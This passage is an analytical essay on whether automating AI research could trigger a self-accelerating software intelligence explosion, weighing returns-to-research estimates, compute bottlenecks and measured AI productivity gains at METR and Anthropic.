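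Other systems give reasons for caution. AIDE² improved its own research agent several times in succession, but *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Duan et al., 2026) notes that it is still unresolved whether its improver has an advantage over a strong baseline. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that, with equal budgets, automatically rewriting an agent's surrounding code does not consistently beat simply using more computing on each answer.

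The same paper describes STOP, in which a program that improves other programs is run on its own code. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the underlying model and fell with weaker models. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a mind below some threshold makes no useful changes to itself, although here the threshold depended on a model that STOP could not change.

An agent's skill at a task is also an imperfect guide to its ability to improve itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. They instead judge an agent by the performance of all its descendants. If such mismatches are common, benchmark scores could rise without an increase in the supply of design effort.

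### Returns to human research, folded in

These experiments cover a few weeks of search around a frozen model. To draw conclusions about AI research as a whole, other researchers have measured the returns to human research and then considered what would happen if the resulting improvements sped up the research itself, as Yudkowsky did with evolution. For most of the history of AI, people did nearly all the research, and their brains did not improve along with the software.

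In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, by which they mean everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the code around a model. They define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If research input doubles twice while software doubles three times, r is 1.5.

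This r is the exponent a of the returns curve, not the exponent that Ord uses. Eth and Davidson's loop speeds up if r is above 1, which is the ab condition with b = 1. Each doubling of software takes about 21% less time than the one before if r is 1.5, and about 35% more if r is 0.7.

Eth and Davidson measure output by the computing power that software needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In image recognition, for example, the best algorithms of 2017 needed one-eighteenth as much computing power to run as those of 2012. They measure input by the number of human researchers in the field. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

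*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents a wide range of estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but some estimates fall below it, and Ho and Whitfill consider the data on inputs and outputs very imperfect.

Newer figures give a similar range. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth the return to research equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take research effort to have roughly tripled each year. The table applies this formula and growth rate to the estimates of software progress they collected.

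| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (initial training of language models) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

The method repeats the inference from hominids, but with human researchers in place of natural selection. The data are far better, because people can count researchers and chips and rerun old software to measure its efficiency.

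Going from one improver to another still requires an assumption about feedback. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets cognitive labor proportional to the level of software and holds computing power for experiments constant. The first assumption, which Yudkowsky also made as G(I) = I, is based on the idea that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Historical data on human researchers cannot confirm this assumption.

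Limited computing power could weaken the feedback. Suppose research effort is the square root of thinking work multiplied by the number of experiments. If software doubles but the number of experiments stays fixed, effort rises only 1.41-fold, so b is 0.5 and r must exceed 2 for the loop to speed up. Only the last estimate in the table is above 2, and by a small margin.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments. If the number of experiments doubled along with software, b would return to 1. Their argument works for experiments that stay useful at the same size, but some discoveries may appear only in very large models. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

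Training a new model also takes months, which limits how quickly each gain can feed back into research. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training as well. They think both obstacles would slow progress, but that there are plausible ways around them.

A less obvious problem is that r describes a period in which computing power was growing fast. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements pay off mainly at large scale. They illustrate the extreme case with this formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

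ability = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, improving A from 1 to 100 raises ability from 100 to 10,000, and improving A further adds nothing. Someone who measured returns while T was rising would not have seen this limit. Rising selection pressure creates the same difficulty in the hominid record.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the research for people to measure b more directly. The best evidence would be a randomized experiment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had sped them up. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR considered the data from a follow-up too compromised to give a reliable result, although some people have since claimed that it found an 18%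 gain.

The follow-up failed partly because AI had become so useful. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and others chose their tasks to avoid working without it. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to count the hours spent on each task. METR thinks that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

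Surveys are easier to run. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how much AI had helped them. They typically reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of three days saves a lot of time, but the display may be worth little. The reported speed gains may also be wrong, since the developers in the 2025 experiment misjudged their own speed.

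Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merged code measures activity, since nobody wants the code for its own sake. If writing code takes up 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project takes 65% as long, so research speeds up about 1.5-fold. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents have made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

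AI has also begun to help decide what to do next. Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Better decisions are closer to the feedback required for a loop than the number of lines of code is, but they don't establish that software efficiency is growing faster. Estimates of that growth are uncertain after 2024 because companies disclose so little about the computing they use.

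Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough test of the whole loop. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns results on many benchmarks into one score. The loop sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

Ability rises 6.5 points when software efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. With a return to research of 1, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped with engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points.

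On these figures, ab is about 0.56, so the loop amplifies progress but does not sustain an acceleration by itself. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to raise productivity about twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point raised productivity by a little over 4%.

But the conclusion depends on the return to research. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year while effort triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The fourfold gain would exceed that threshold. The 9% is also an average over a period when the benefit was rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

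They also suggest estimating the gain from spending. If the work done by AI researchers depends on how many a company runs and how capable each is, the gain per point is the share of the research budget spent on running them, multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach a gain of 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. Companies have not published that share.

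Most existing studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, but the feedback loop depends on how much more a better AI adds. If one model makes researchers four times as productive and its successor also makes them four times as productive, AI is very useful but the latest improvement produced no feedback. Cunningham and colleagues would like an experiment that randomly gives researchers more or less capable models. This would measure how much feedback a better model produces, much as the test with frozen editors did for small agents.

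Even a measured slope above the threshold might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts like this because AI will probably help more with easily checked work, such as making existing code run faster, than with designing new kinds of model.

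Figures from a single company could also miss part of the loop. Burtsev shows that AI research as a whole can amplify its own progress even when no single laboratory does. Suppose that each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory, and to one 0.5 times as large at the other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory would measure a ratio of 0.6 on its own, but the ratio for the pair is 1.1.
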